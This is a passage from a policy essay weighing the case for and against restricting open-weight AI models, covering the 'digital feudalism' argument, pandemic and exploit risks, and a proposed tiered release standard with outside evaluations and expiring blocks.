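Another response is to compete. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for developers of open weights. Good American models could draw hospitals and businesses away from less careful developers, but attackers will still choose whichever model helps them most.

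### Which mistake is worse?

The deepest disagreement is about whether it is worse for a regulator to block a harmless model or to allow a dangerous one. Closed developers mostly fear the second mistake, but the commentary in AI Frontiers makes the case for fearing the first. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It also argues that they should have evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence before restricting a model, as they would before restricting electricity or the web.

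The argument rests on two main claims. The first is that developers are only part of society's defence. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials, so a model without safeguards doesn't lead directly to disaster. The second is that keeping open models behind the frontier does harm every day. Businesses and public agencies would have to rent their most important tools from a few companies and trust their promises about privacy and reliability, an arrangement AI Frontiers calls "digital feudalism".

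This is a good argument against vague fears, and against a permanent rule that open models must stay behind. Like the July letter's demand for demonstrated harm, it is much weaker when the possible harm is a pandemic. The commentary's claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages was also more plausible in August 2025, when it was written, and GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits makes it hard to defend now.

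Even so, the two sides agree more on procedure than on principle. The same commentary would accept a requirement that frontier developers get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document a considered decision. OpenAI's blueprint proposes little more than that. The same-procedures rule could therefore gain support even from people who reject any ceiling.

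To set a ceiling, the two sides don't need to agree on one rule for every danger. A standard could permit release by default, perhaps after a fixed delay for patching, where harm is limited and defenders can recover. It could require evidence of safety before release where a single attack could kill millions. A block on release could also expire after six months unless the regulator produced new evidence to renew it. Open-weight developers would then have some protection against temporary precautions becoming permanent, and closed developers would get the delay they want before an irreversible step.
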